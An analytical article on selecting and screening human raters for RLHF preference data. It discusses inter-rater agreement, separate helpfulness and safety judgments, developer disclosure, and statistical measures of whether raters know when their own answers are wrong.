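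The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it had learned from the raters' choices. This makes sense if many of the raters' mistakes were random, because training on thousands of choices averages out such mistakes.

In one test, the preference model scored a detailed but wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of not knowing. The researchers had written both answers, and they suggest that the model may have failed partly because it was trained only on text by other models. But ratings from people who don't check facts would also have done little to train it to score confident, wrong answers lower.

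The average agreement of 63% doesn't show whether good writers are good judges, because Anthropic didn't compare the labels of good and poor writers on the same conversations. The three projects also differ in too many ways for their agreement rates to show which screen worked best. For example, OpenAI's summary raters had a narrower task, more feedback, and video calls with researchers about disagreements.

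Anthropic's interface also let raters indicate how strongly they preferred one response. The researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest rating and weighted the rest equally. OpenAI had instead asked raters how confident they were. Anthropic could therefore discard a choice that a rater was certain about, if the rater thought the answer was only very slightly better. Neither company used these ratings to decide whom to hire.

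### Changing the question instead of the raters

Raters sometimes disagree because a single question covers two different qualities. For example, a user might request advice on selling customers cars that don't run. A refusal is safe but doesn't do what the user asked. One careful rater might prefer the refusal, and another might prefer a response that gives the advice. If the answer key favors the refusal, the second rater loses a point for weighing safety and helpfulness differently, even if both raters agree on which response is safer and which is more helpful.

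*Safe RLHF* (2023) tested the effect of having raters judge helpfulness and safety separately. When raters made a single overall choice, they agreed with one another 61.65% of the time. When they judged the two separately, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Their agreement with the researchers also increased.

An improvement of five to seven points is about as large as the gain OpenAI got from asking three raters instead of one. Some raters who look unreliable on an overall ranking may therefore be able to answer a clearer question. A developer that rejects them before fixing the question will lose good raters and may keep those who happen to share its priorities.

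Meta also separated helpfulness from safety when it trained the chat version of Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a reward model for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, a refusal to help with the car fraud scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness, while an explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Raters marked responses as safe or unsafe while comparing them, so the researchers could also see conflicts between safety and helpfulness in the human labels.

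For screening, the same approach would score candidates separately on each quality. A developer could then see whether a candidate missed a danger or noticed it but still considered the answer useful. A candidate who missed the danger may need training or may be unsuitable, while one who noticed it may only need to know which quality the developer prioritizes.

### What developers disclose now

Information about raters has become harder to find. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documentation of six families of language models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It covers releases up to GPT-5 in August 2025. One of its ten questions was how each developer had hired, selected and prepared its raters.

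Chalkidis found that developers mostly describe the form of their preference data, such as choices between two responses, but give few details about how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. He especially criticizes recent releases that don't disclose how the developers collected human feedback, arguing that this hides the work of the people who provided it. Developers also say little about how they filter the data, so readers can't tell whether a company later removes raters' labels.

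Chalkidis's study is a working paper by one author, and it relies on published documents. A company may have a detailed screening process that it keeps secret for commercial reasons. Developers may also say little about how they select raters partly because training has changed. Chalkidis notes that they increasingly use feedback generated by AI models, which reduces the number of human comparisons they need. But someone still has to judge whether the AI's feedback is good, and if people do this, how the developer chose them matters at least as much as before.

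Some projects still publish more. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models built by six research institutions with government funding. The project created a dataset of 100,000 preference examples, and its report has separate sections on recruiting and training raters, the criteria they applied, and quality assurance. The institutions had a particular reason to be open, because they wanted to offer an alternative to commercial models that outsiders can't inspect.

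Specialised vendors make the commercial developers' practices still harder to assess. A vendor may set the entry test and write the answer key, and the developer may then screen the raters again. If neither publishes the key or the cutoff, "vetted experts" could mean raters who have relevant degrees, who passed a hard test, or who agreed with a project manager on a handful of examples.

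## What a pass mark can and cannot reveal about confidence

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic used raters' stated confidence to decide whom to hire. Like most entry tests and gold questions, OpenAI's agreement tests counted answers that matched a key. That count doesn't show whether raters know which of their answers are wrong, since two raters can get the same score even if only one of them can tell.

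### Two raters with the same score

Suppose raters A and B each answer 100 two-choice gold questions, and the answer key is correct for all of them. After each answer, they state how likely it is to be correct. Both say 95% on 70 questions and 50% on the other 30, and both get 80 right.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right when 95% sure | 67 of 70 (96%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| Right when 50% sure | 13 of 30 (43%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
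| Right in total | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Rater A is guessing when he says he is 50% confident, while rater B is right 80% of the time whatever confidence she states. A requester who rechecked the 30 answers each rater marked as doubtful would find 17 of A's 20 mistakes but only 6 of B's. Rechecking 30 of B's answers at random would also find 6 mistakes on average.

The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950 for probability forecasts, puts a number on this difference. It takes the stated probability $f$ and the outcome $c$ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and averages the squared gap over all $N$ answers:

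$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, a wrong answer at 95% adds 0.9025, and any answer at 50% adds 0.25. Rater A's average is about 0.10 and rater B's is about 0.20. With the same 80 right answers, B would have scored 0.16 if she had said 80% every time instead of varying her confidence.

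*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a review of ways to measure how well people judge their own answers, describes a formula that splits the score into three parts. Resolution reduces the score, while the other two parts add to it.

| Part | What it measures | Rater A | Rater B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome variance | How mixed the right and wrong answers are | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
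| Calibration error | The squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence | 0.0014 | 0.0428 |
| Resolution | How much accuracy differs between levels of confidence | 0.0576 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.1038 | 0.2028 |

The test score determines only the outcome variance, which is the same for both raters.

The type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only metacognitive sensitivity. "Type 2" refers to judgments about one's own answers rather than about the items. The type-2 AUROC is the probability that a rater was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 means that it carries no information.

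Rater A was 95% sure of 67 of his 80 right answers (84%) and of 3 of his 20 wrong ones (15%). With only two levels of confidence, the area is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.8375 - 0.15}{2} \approx 0.84$$

Rater B was 95% sure of 70% of her right answers and 70% of her wrong ones, so her type-2 AUROC is 0.50.

If two raters each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, a pass mark of 75 admits both and a pass mark of 85 rejects both, even if their confidence differs. Raising the pass mark doesn't help much, because raters with the same high score can still differ widely in confidence. If raters never state a confidence below 50%, someone with 80 right answers could have a Brier score anywhere from 0.05 to 0.40, and someone with 90 could have one from 0.025 to 0.325. In both cases, the type-2 AUROC could be anything from 0 to 1.

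Asking raters to estimate their own total wouldn't distinguish A from B either. If they add up their stated probabilities, both expect 81.5 right answers, which is nearly correct. Fleming and Lau note more generally that a single rating of one's overall performance can't separate a habit of sounding too sure or too modest from an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Comparing average confidence with accuracy has the same weakness, because it would give A and B identical results. Solomon and Shraga (2023) made this comparison in *LOUC* for 147 people, who each judged 30 times whether fields in two databases corresponded. Solomon and Shraga also rescaled confidence so that 50%, the level of a guess, counted as 0, but they did not rescale accuracy. This would make A and B both look underconfident by 17 points, although their average confidence is slightly above their accuracy.

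### Separating self-knowledge from skill

The type-2 AUROC tends to be higher for raters who are better at the task, which is a drawback in a screen. People can't tell their lucky guesses from their unlucky ones, and less skilled raters guess more often. Under the model described below, a rater whose confidence is as informative as possible has a type-2 AUROC of about 0.67 if he is right on 70% of items and about 0.86 if he is right on 90%. A value of 0.67 is therefore the best the first rater could achieve, but a poor result for the second. A requester who set a minimum value would partly be testing competence again.

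Maniscalco and Lau developed a measure called meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime") to deal with this. It uses signal detection theory, a model of how people decide from uncertain evidence. Suppose a rater has to say whether each of many summaries contains an error.

1. The theory assumes that each summary gives the rater a certain amount of evidence of an error, which the model treats as a single number. Summaries with errors give higher numbers on average, but both kinds vary. The usual version assumes two bell curves of equal width.
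2. The rater answers "error" when the number is above a cutoff. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. It measures how well the rater can tell the two kinds apart, whether the cutoff is strict or lenient.
3. The further the evidence is from the cutoff, the more confident the rater should be. For a rater who uses all the evidence in this way, d′ and the cutoff determine how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones.
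4. Meta-d′ comes from working backwards. It is the d′ that such an ideal rater would need to produce the confidence ratings that the real rater gave. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, describes this as reverse engineering the accuracy that the confidence judgments imply.

To calculate d′, the researcher needs the share of real errors that the rater caught and the share of accurate summaries that the rater wrongly flagged:

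$$d' = z(\text{caught}) - z(\text{wrongly flagged})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. If raters A and B both catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 20% of accurate summaries, each has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives what Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the rater's confidence uses all the evidence behind the answers, and a ratio of 0.7 means 30% of that evidence is lost. Greater skill raises both meta-d′ and d′, so an ideal rater has a ratio of 1 whether they get 70% or 90% of the items right. *Contested science*, a study of how people interpret evidence, gives a similar example of two participants who both have a d′ of 2 but differ in meta-d′.

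Rater B's ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0 because her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy. A rater with the same d′ and a ratio of 1, who also reported 95% confidence on 70 items, would be right on about 62 of those 70 and about 18 of the other 30. Rater A's confidence separated his right answers from his wrong ones better than that. His meta-d′ is about 3.2 and his ratio about 1.9, as if his confidence drew on more evidence than his answers did.

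The likely reason is that the model assumes all items are equally difficult. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) gives an extreme example in which half of the items are impossible and half are obvious. People would get 75% right and could easily assign low confidence to the impossible ones. The paper also reanalyses data from 31 people who judged which of two displays contained a higher-contrast pattern. When the analysis included all levels of difficulty instead of only the most common one, the average ratio rose by 0.18 and the type-2 AUROC by 0.03, though d′ hardly changed. Rater A's answers also look like an extreme mixture, with 70 items he could judge and 30 on which he was guessing.

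This makes the ratio unreliable for comparing raters who answered different mixtures of gold questions. It may not be a problem for a requester who wants to know which labels to recheck, because real work also mixes easy and hard items, and a rater who can tell them apart is useful. For that purpose, a type-2 AUROC from a representative sample of the work is probably more relevant than the ratio.

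Dayan proposes another measure that doesn't need the bell curves. It quantifies how much a rater's stated confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. At 80% accuracy, that uncertainty starts at 0.72 bits. Rater A's confidence removes 0.25 bits, or about a third, and rater B's removes none.

Even when difficulty is constant, the ratio doesn't perfectly separate self-knowledge from skill. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) found, in simulations and in data from many experiments, that the ratio tended to fall slightly as d′ rose. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead gave a measure that depended much more on d′.

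### How many questions a stable estimate needs

In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures, including all those above except the Brier score and Dayan's measure. The data came from experiments in which people answered two-choice questions about something they saw, such as whether a grid contained more X's or O's, and rated their confidence.

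The table shows how consistent people's results were across the two measurements, where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means none. The last column uses a simpler measure, a person's average confidence when right minus their average confidence when wrong.

| Questions | Two halves of the same data (average of all measures) | Meta-d′/d′, different days | Confidence gap, different days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
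| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Rahnev recommends at least 100 questions per person, and ideally 400 or more when comparing individuals, as a screening test does. Even with 400 questions, a person's ratio on one day was a poor guide to their ratio on another. The confidence gap was more stable, but it depends strongly on skill, which was itself fairly stable.

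Average confidence was much easier to measure. Its consistency between days was above 0.86 even with 50 questions. A requester can therefore learn quickly how confident a rater usually sounds, but needs far more data to learn whether the rater sounds more confident when their answers are right.

The figures for different days come from a single experiment with 70 people, so they may not hold elsewhere. The jump from 0.42 to 0.86 in the second column is also odd, because doubling the length of a test would normally raise a consistency of 0.42 to only about 0.59. The difference between 50 and 100 questions may therefore be smaller than these figures suggest.

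Guggenmos found lower consistency in a larger collection of experiments. With fewer than 400 questions in each half, the ratio's correlation between halves was at most about 0.6. On average, a person's ratio in one half was no closer to their ratio in the other half than to the group average. Rahnev attributes the difference to the varied tasks and conditions in Guggenmos's data. Rating chatbot answers is varied work too, so Guggenmos's less favourable figures may be the better guide. Guggenmos considers 400 questions a sensible minimum and recommends items that people get right about 80% of the time.

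Ordinary qualification tests have far fewer than 400 questions. Morinaga and colleagues used seven to ten, and the unusually long test for *RiskCueBench* had 50. Gold questions accumulate slowly during the work. If one item in 20 is gold, a rater must label 8,000 items to answer 400 gold questions. If one in five is gold, the rater must still label 2,000.

Comparing two long chatbot answers may also take several minutes, while a participant in a perception experiment can answer in seconds. At three minutes each, 400 comparisons would take 20 hours. A developer might accept that for an expert it plans to employ for a year, but not for a freelancer who will work for a week.

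How a developer asks for confidence may reduce the number somewhat. Among studies with at least 400 questions, Guggenmos found an average correlation between halves of 0.83 when people gave their answer and confidence in one response, and 0.51 when they gave them separately. These were different experiments, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. A scale running from "certainly the left answer" to "certainly the right answer" would collect both at once.

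### A good rater makes too few mistakes

Measuring sensitivity requires both right and wrong answers. In the example of raters A and B, the standard error of the type-2 AUROC is about 0.04 for A and 0.06 for B, which is small enough to tell them apart. About four fifths of the variance comes from the 20 wrong answers, because there are so few of them.

On a 20-question test with a 90% pass mark, a rater can pass with at most two errors. Among passing raters whose true accuracy is 90%, about 18% have made no errors, 40% have made one and 42% have made two. The type-2 AUROC is undefined for a rater with no errors. For a rater with two, the share of errors made with high confidence can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

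Suppose A and B each passed such a test with two errors and kept the same confidence habits. About 9% of the time, both of B's errors would fall among her doubtful answers, making her look like A. About 28% of the time, A would be 95% confident in at least one wrong answer. A and B also differ unusually widely in self-knowledge, so two errors each would be even weaker evidence about a more typical pair.

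A rater who is right 80% of the time needs to answer about 100 questions to produce 20 errors for study. At 90% accuracy, that rises to about 200 questions, and at 95% to about 400. Rahnev excluded people with more than 95% accuracy from his analysis because their results can be unstable. *RiskCueBench* required more than 98% agreement on whether each video showed a risk, so everyone who passed its test was above Rahnev's cutoff.

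Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions and a rater is independently wrong on another 5%, about half of the rater's apparent errors are really errors in the key.

Harder questions would produce more errors. A developer could keep its normal test for competence and add a separate set of questions that candidates get about 80% right. Mixing a few very hard questions into an easy set would inflate the estimates in the way Rahnev and Fleming describe. The answer key is also most likely to be wrong on hard questions, so the extra errors are useful only if someone has checked the key carefully.

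### Does confidence matter if nobody records it?

A developer could argue that none of this affects its model, because most RLHF data contains no confidence ratings and a reward model can learn only from what is in the data. Raters A and B would then be equally useful, and a test of accuracy would be enough.

RLHF preference data generally record only which of two outputs a rater preferred. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the core record as a label for that choice, and Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) say in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF typically collects only the direction of a preference.

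In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons described in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), raters could mark a tie or say whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. These ratings record how strongly raters preferred a response, not how confident they were in their judgment. OpenAI asked the people rating its summaries how confident they were and used their answers to filter one set of labels, but this was an exception among the projects described earlier.

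Raters' confidence can affect a reward model by changing the labels they give, even though the model can't learn from a confidence score that isn't in its data. Raters who notice that they are unsure may look something up, mark a tie, skip the item or pass it to someone more senior. The table shows what would happen if A and B did this with the 30 items on which they were 50% sure.

| What the rater does with the 30 items | Rater A's final labels | Rater B's final labels |
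| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers anyway | 80 of 100 right | 80 of 100 right |
| Looks up each one and finds the answer | 97 of 100 right | 86 of 100 right |
| Passes them to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time | 94 of 100 right | 83 of 100 right |
| Skips them or marks ties, and the developer drops them | 67 of 70 right | 56 of 70 right |

Rater B does as much extra work as A, or takes up as much of a reviewer's time, but gains much less from it. When the developer drops the doubtful items, B gains nothing and the developer loses 24 correct labels. In all of these cases, the accuracy of the raters' confidence has changed the contents of the dataset, even though the dataset contains no confidence ratings.

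Ties are also ambiguous. A rater may mark a tie because she is confident the two responses are equally good or because she can't decide. If the developer leaves ties out of training, raters' decisions about when to mark a tie determine which judgments the model learns from.

Raters who are forced to choose may still have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions about values without holding an opinion, and that RLHF then treats those answers as real preferences. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority view of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This is evidence of inconsistency rather than low confidence, and those raters may not have known that they had no settled view. But a rater who did know could not have reported it in a dataset that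 records only a choice.

The defence is stronger on the point about looking things up. If gold questions appear unannounced among the real items and raters may use the same sources for both, A's score on gold would rise to 97% and B's to 86%, so an accuracy test would distinguish them without asking about confidence. The same applies to skipping, if the developer scores only the gold questions that raters chose to answer. The quality of the final labels is what matters for the data, and gold questions measure it more directly than a type-2 AUROC does.

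This works only if raters can do the same things in the check as on the job. On a timed entry test with no outside sources and no option to skip, A and B both score 80%, and the difference between them appears only later. If the key contains no ties and the developer counts a tie as a wrong answer, A loses points for answering "tie" when he knows he would be guessing. Gold questions must also be as hard as the real items, because neither rater has much reason to hesitate on easy ones.

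The case for testing only accuracy is strongest where raters have little opportunity or reason to act on their doubts. Someone paid a fixed amount per comparison loses money by checking a source, and Anthropic's raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. If raters answer every item immediately, however unsure they are, the accuracy of their confidence doesn't affect the labels. It also matters less when raters are very accurate. A rater who is right on 98% of items makes only two errors per hundred, and measuring that rater's confidence may cost more than correcting those errors. But many RLHF comparisons are harder than this. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs of summaries.

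Not recording confidence is also the developer's choice. With confidence ratings, the developer could recheck A's 30 doubtful labels and correct 17 of his 20 mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues give some evidence that it is useful to know more than which answer a rater chose. Their method ranks each rater's comparisons by how strong the preference seems, using signals such as how quickly the rater answered. In simulations, it matched the performance of a standard method while using 61% to 83% as much data. But the response times in those simulations were artificial, and the method ranks strength of preference rather than confidence, so the result doesn't show that asking raters how sure they are would help as much.

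Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that explicit ratings take extra effort to collect and depend on how well raters can judge themselves. Ranking each rater's comparisons separately, like OpenAI's individual thresholds, corrects for differences in how people use a scale, but it can't make B's confidence informative. A developer who paid both raters to report their confidence would get useful information only from A, and couldn't tell from their identical test scores which rater that was.

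## Whether raters know when they are wrong, and whether the skill transfers

Two raters with the same score can differ widely in how well they judge their own answers. Screening for accuracy could still select raters who are better at this on average, if people who are good at a task also tend to know when they are wrong. Suppose both abilities follow a bell curve, their correlation is 0.3, and the screen admits the more accurate half of applicants. About 60% of those admitted would then be better than the median applicant at judging their own answers, compared with 50% under random selection. With a correlation of 0.5, the share would be 67%.

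### Confidence in relevance judgments

In *Effects of objective and subjective competence on the reliability of crowdsourced relevance judgments*, Samimi, Ravana and colleagues had 154 people on CrowdFlower judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. Ten people judged each of 160 pairs of topic and page, and the page was relevant in half of the pairs. After each judgment, they rated their confidence, the difficulty of the judgment and their knowledge of the topic on four-point scales. The answer key came from the official assessors of TREC, a research programme for testing search engines.

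The raters also took a ten-question vocabulary test with every batch of four judgments. The researchers discarded batches with a vocabulary score of three or less, which left 1,276 judgments.

| Confidence | Judgments | Share that matched the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (not confident) | 44 | 48% |
| 2 | 170 | 61% |
| 3 | 530 | 69% |
| 4 (very confident) | 532 | 73% |

Raters were right more often when they were more confident, but the difference would be of limited use to a requester. Rechecking the 214 judgments with a confidence of 1 or 2 would mean redoing 17% of the work and would find 90 of the 393 errors, compared with about 66 if the same number were chosen at random. Raters made more than a third of the errors with the highest confidence. The type-2 AUROC, calculated from these totals, is about 0.56, where 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help distinguish correct judgments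 from errors.

The question about difficulty worked slightly better. Raters were right on 81% of the judgments they found easiest and 58% of those they found hardest, which gives an AUROC of about 0.59.

Raters' claimed knowledge of the topic predicted their performance poorly. Those who claimed the most knowledge did worst, at 60%, and those who chose the second-lowest level did best, at 76%. Samimi and colleagues suggest that incompetent people may overestimate what they know, or that knowledgeable people may have stronger opinions and so disagree with the original assessor more often. The second explanation is plausible because TREC assessors agree with one another only 70% to 80% of the time. The result is a reason for caution about OpenAI's self-assessment for InstructGPT, which asked candidates which topics they were comfortable with, because that question is closer to claimed knowledge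 than to confidence in a particular answer.

The confidence result may partly reflect how the researchers scored the answers. Raters could choose "don't know", and the totals imply that the researchers counted about 40 such answers as wrong. If many of these came with the lowest confidence, some of the drop in accuracy at the bottom of the scale came from raters who declined to judge. The table also pools all raters' answers, so confidence and accuracy could rise together because some raters are both more confident and more accurate than others, even if none can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones.

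Vocabulary did predict accuracy. Raters who scored nine or ten on the vocabulary test matched the key 76% of the time, compared with 62% for those who scored four to eight. But Samimi and colleagues didn't test whether high scorers' confidence was also more informative. Their study supports using a vocabulary test to find accurate raters, but it doesn't show that the test would find raters who know when they are wrong.

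### Do accurate raters judge themselves better?

Solomon and Shraga's result at first looks like the opposite. Their participants judged whether fields in two databases corresponded. Among participants with the same average confidence, the more accurate ones were more underconfident.

This has to happen because their measure is average confidence minus accuracy. If two people both average 70% confidence, but one is right 70% of the time and the other 85%, they score 0 and −15 points. The comparison holds confidence fixed, so it can't show whether people become more confident as they become more accurate, or whether they can identify their own mistakes.

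Solomon and Shraga also found that people looked more underconfident on decisions that took them longer, which may have been the harder ones. Their rescaling of confidence, which turns 50% into 0, can produce this pattern too, even for someone who is perfectly calibrated. Suppose her confidence and accuracy are both 90% on quick decisions and both 80% on slow ones. Rescaling lowers her confidence to 80% and 60%, so she appears underconfident by 10 points on quick decisions and 20 on slow ones.

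Another of their results, more useful for screening, is that participants answered "match" 63% of the time, although only half of the pairs of fields really matched. The totals imply that they were right 26 percentage points more often on true matches than on non-matches, while their confidence was similar for both. The same people would therefore appear more underconfident if the gold questions were mostly true matches than if they were mostly non-matches.

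The participants were also a selected group. Some were students on a database course, and the rest were Prolific workers with an approval rate of at least 95%. The researchers then removed people who performed badly. If weak raters are worse at judging themselves, the study excluded many of the people who would have shown it.

### The claim that raters are usually reliable

In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, a master's thesis on assigning items to raters, Mortágua (2025) writes that multiple studies show that raters' confidence scores are usually reliable. She adds that unskilled raters tend to overestimate their skills and very skilled experts tend to underestimate theirs. If this caveat is right, confidence scores are least trustworthy among the raters who make the most mistakes, and requesters who haven't screened for competence should be wary of them.

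Her support for the first half of the claim is thin. She cites two studies. In one, *Leveraging the Potentials of Dedicated Collaborative Interactive Learning* (Calma, Oeste-Reiß and colleagues, 2018), seven students with driving licences labelled 17,400 photos of traffic signs that the researchers had chosen for being hard to classify with certainty. Each photo appeared for one second, and the students had seven seconds in total to choose a label and say how certain they were. They labelled 16,567 correctly and expressed some uncertainty about 19.1% of their labels.

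Calma and colleagues don't report how accurate the students were at each level of certainty, so their results don't show that the certainty was reliable. The students were uncertain about roughly 3,320 labels, but only 833 labels in total were wrong or missing. Anywhere from none to all of those 833 could have been among the uncertain labels. Even if all of them were, at least about 75% of the uncertain labels were correct.

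The other study is by Wallace and colleagues (2011). Herde and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, cite it and one further study for a weaker claim, that raters can reliably estimate their performance "in some domains". Mortágua says she relied heavily on this survey, but she changes "in some domains" to "usually".

According to Herde and colleagues, Wallace's raters could either label an item or answer "uncertain". Such an option can show whether people know when to abstain, but not whether the labels they give are more accurate when they feel 95% sure than when they feel 60% sure.

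Some methods for choosing raters, such as one by Du and Ling that Calma and colleagues describe, assume that a more confident answer is more likely to be correct. Mortágua tested her own method on simulated raters, whose behaviour she had specified in advance. Neither the assumption nor the test is evidence about how well real raters judge themselves.

### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

Mortágua's caveat refers to the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on a test greatly overestimated their performance, while those who did well tended to underestimate theirs. They argued that weak performers lack the knowledge they need to notice their mistakes. Someone who doesn't know the difference between relative and absolute risk, for example, will misread the summary of the stroke trial and see nothing wrong with his answer. Gadiraju and colleagues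 later found the same pattern among crowdsourcing raters.

Critics object that a general tendency to think oneself better than average, combined with regression to the mean, can produce the pattern even if everyone is equally good at judging themselves. Regression to the mean occurs because people with very low scores have, on average, had some bad luck, and people with very high scores have had some good luck.

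Suppose that raters' true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of about six points. They take a 35-question test, on which luck adds an error of about eight points. Each rater also estimates their own accuracy. Every rater's estimate is five points too high on average, with a random error of about eight points, so nobody has more self-knowledge than anyone else. The table sorts the raters by their scores on the first test and shows how they would do on a second test of the same length.

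| Group | First test | Self-estimate | Gap | Second test | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | 57% | 70% | +13 | 65% | +5 |
| Second quarter | 67% | 74% | +7 | 69% | +5 |
| Third quarter | 73% | 76% | +3 | 71% | +5 |
| Highest quarter | 83% | 80% | −3 | 75% | +5 |

When raters' estimates of their own scores are compared with their results on the first test, the weakest raters seem very overconfident and the strongest seem to underestimate themselves. Every group is overconfident by the same five points when the estimates are compared with the second test instead. The apparent difference between groups came from using the noisy first score both to sort the raters and to judge their estimates.

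This matters to a requester who admits the top quarter. The new raters seem underconfident on the entry test because luck helped raise their scores, and the requester may conclude that their confidence is safe to rely on. Once they start work, their accuracy falls and they turn out to be overconfident. A second test with new questions would reveal this before the work began.

The objection shows that the usual graph is weak evidence, but not that skilled and unskilled people judge themselves equally well. Better evidence comes from comparing groups sorted by something other than the test score. *Modelling Cognitive Bias in Crowdsourcing Systems* (Saab, Elhajj and colleagues, 2019) describes one such comparison by Prelec and colleagues. They asked people who worked with art in galleries or museums, and MIT graduate students who had taken no art courses, to judge the prices of 90 modern artworks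 from reproductions.

Giving more weight to confident answers worked better than a simple majority vote for the art professionals but worse for the students, for whom using only the most confident answers was worse still. Regression to the mean can't easily explain this, because the two groups differed in occupation and training rather than in luck on a test. The experiment is therefore some of the better evidence that competence and useful confidence go together.

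This still compares group answers, not how well each person told right answers from wrong ones. Besides having skill, the professionals saw real prices in their work and presumably found out when their guesses were wrong. An entry test might select the students who judge prices best, but it wouldn't give them years of such feedback.

### Does self-knowledge carry over to other tasks?

A requester who measured raters' self-knowledge on one task would want to know whether it predicts their self-knowledge on another. Psychologists call an ability that carries over across tasks domain-general, and they disagree about how domain-general metacognitive sensitivity is. They usually test this by giving the same people two tasks, such as one on perception and one on memory, estimating each person's sensitivity on both, and correlating the results.

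Measurement error makes that correlation hard to interpret. If $r$ is the true correlation between the two abilities, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, then the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Rahnev found that people's ratios of meta-d′ to d′ varied a lot from day to day on the same task. Even if self-knowledge carried over perfectly between two different tasks, ratios measured this unreliably on both would have an expected correlation of only about 0.23 with 100 questions per task and 0.42 with 400.

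With 100 questions per task, a study would need about 145 people to have an 80% chance of detecting even this perfect transfer. If the true correlation were 0.5, it would need about 590. A small study that finds no significant correlation is therefore weak evidence that self-knowledge is specific to each task. However, these figures are based on a single experiment, and testing both tasks on the same day may give more consistent results.

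A high correlation across tasks can also mislead if it is based on raters' average confidence, which is much more stable than their sensitivity to their own mistakes. A rater who sounds sure about medical summaries will probably also sound sure about legal ones out of habit, even if he can't identify his mistakes in either field.

The type-2 AUROC has a different weakness, which is that it rises with accuracy. Morinaga and colleagues' results on cattle images suggest that careful people might do better on two unrelated tasks. If so, raters' AUROCs on the two tasks would be correlated even if the ability to tell when they are wrong didn't transfer. Researchers would have to control for accuracy on both tasks before treating the correlation as evidence of transfer.

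The art experiment suggests that knowing when you are wrong in one subject does not always carry over to another. Graduate students at a leading technical university would probably pass many entry tests and may well know when they are wrong in their own subjects, but their confidence didn't help with art prices. This evidence is indirect, because nobody measured their self-knowledge in engineering or mathematics. It still suggests that developers should test raters' confidence on the kind of material the raters will judge.

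### Easy and hard items

Even within one task, calibration on easy items may not predict calibration on hard ones. People tend to be underconfident when items are easy and overconfident when they are hard, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy does.

Suppose a rater is right on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and her confidence averages 85% on the easy items and 68% on the hard ones. If the gold questions are all easy, she will look underconfident by ten points, and a requester might add ten points to each of her confidence ratings to correct them. Her average confidence on the hard items, where the requester most needs it to be accurate, would then be 78%, which is 18 points too high instead of eight.

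Part of the hard-easy effect comes from the limits of the confidence scale, which runs from 50% to 100% on a yes-or-no question. If items are so easy that the rater is always right, any error in stated confidence must be underconfidence, and if they are so hard that the rater can only guess, it must be overconfidence. Random errors in using the scale are therefore enough to produce some hard-easy effect. The requester has the same problem whatever the cause, particularly because gold sets tend to get easier over time.

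Difficulty may also change how useful confidence is. Saab and colleagues analysed 214,658 answers from people playing along with the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* on a phone app. Players marked each answer as "no idea", "guessing" or "certain", and each question averaged about 100 answers. The researchers compared a plain vote with one that weighted confident answers more heavily.

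Weighting votes by confidence did better than an unweighted vote on the easier questions but worse over all the questions, where counting only the "certain" answers did worst. Saab and colleagues also tried giving the most confident answers the least weight, and this did better than the unweighted vote. They attribute these results to the Dunning-Kruger effect.

The quiz can't establish this, though it may be right. Weights of one, two and three reduce the effective number of votes only slightly. If the three levels were equally common and carried no information, the loss would be about one vote in seven. With around 100 votes per question, that loss alone should seldom change the winner. A more likely reason is that hard quiz questions have tempting wrong answers, and many people feel certain of the same one. Knowledgeable players can make this mistake too. Counting only the "certain" answers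 also discards votes, so its poor result is weaker evidence against confidence than it looks.

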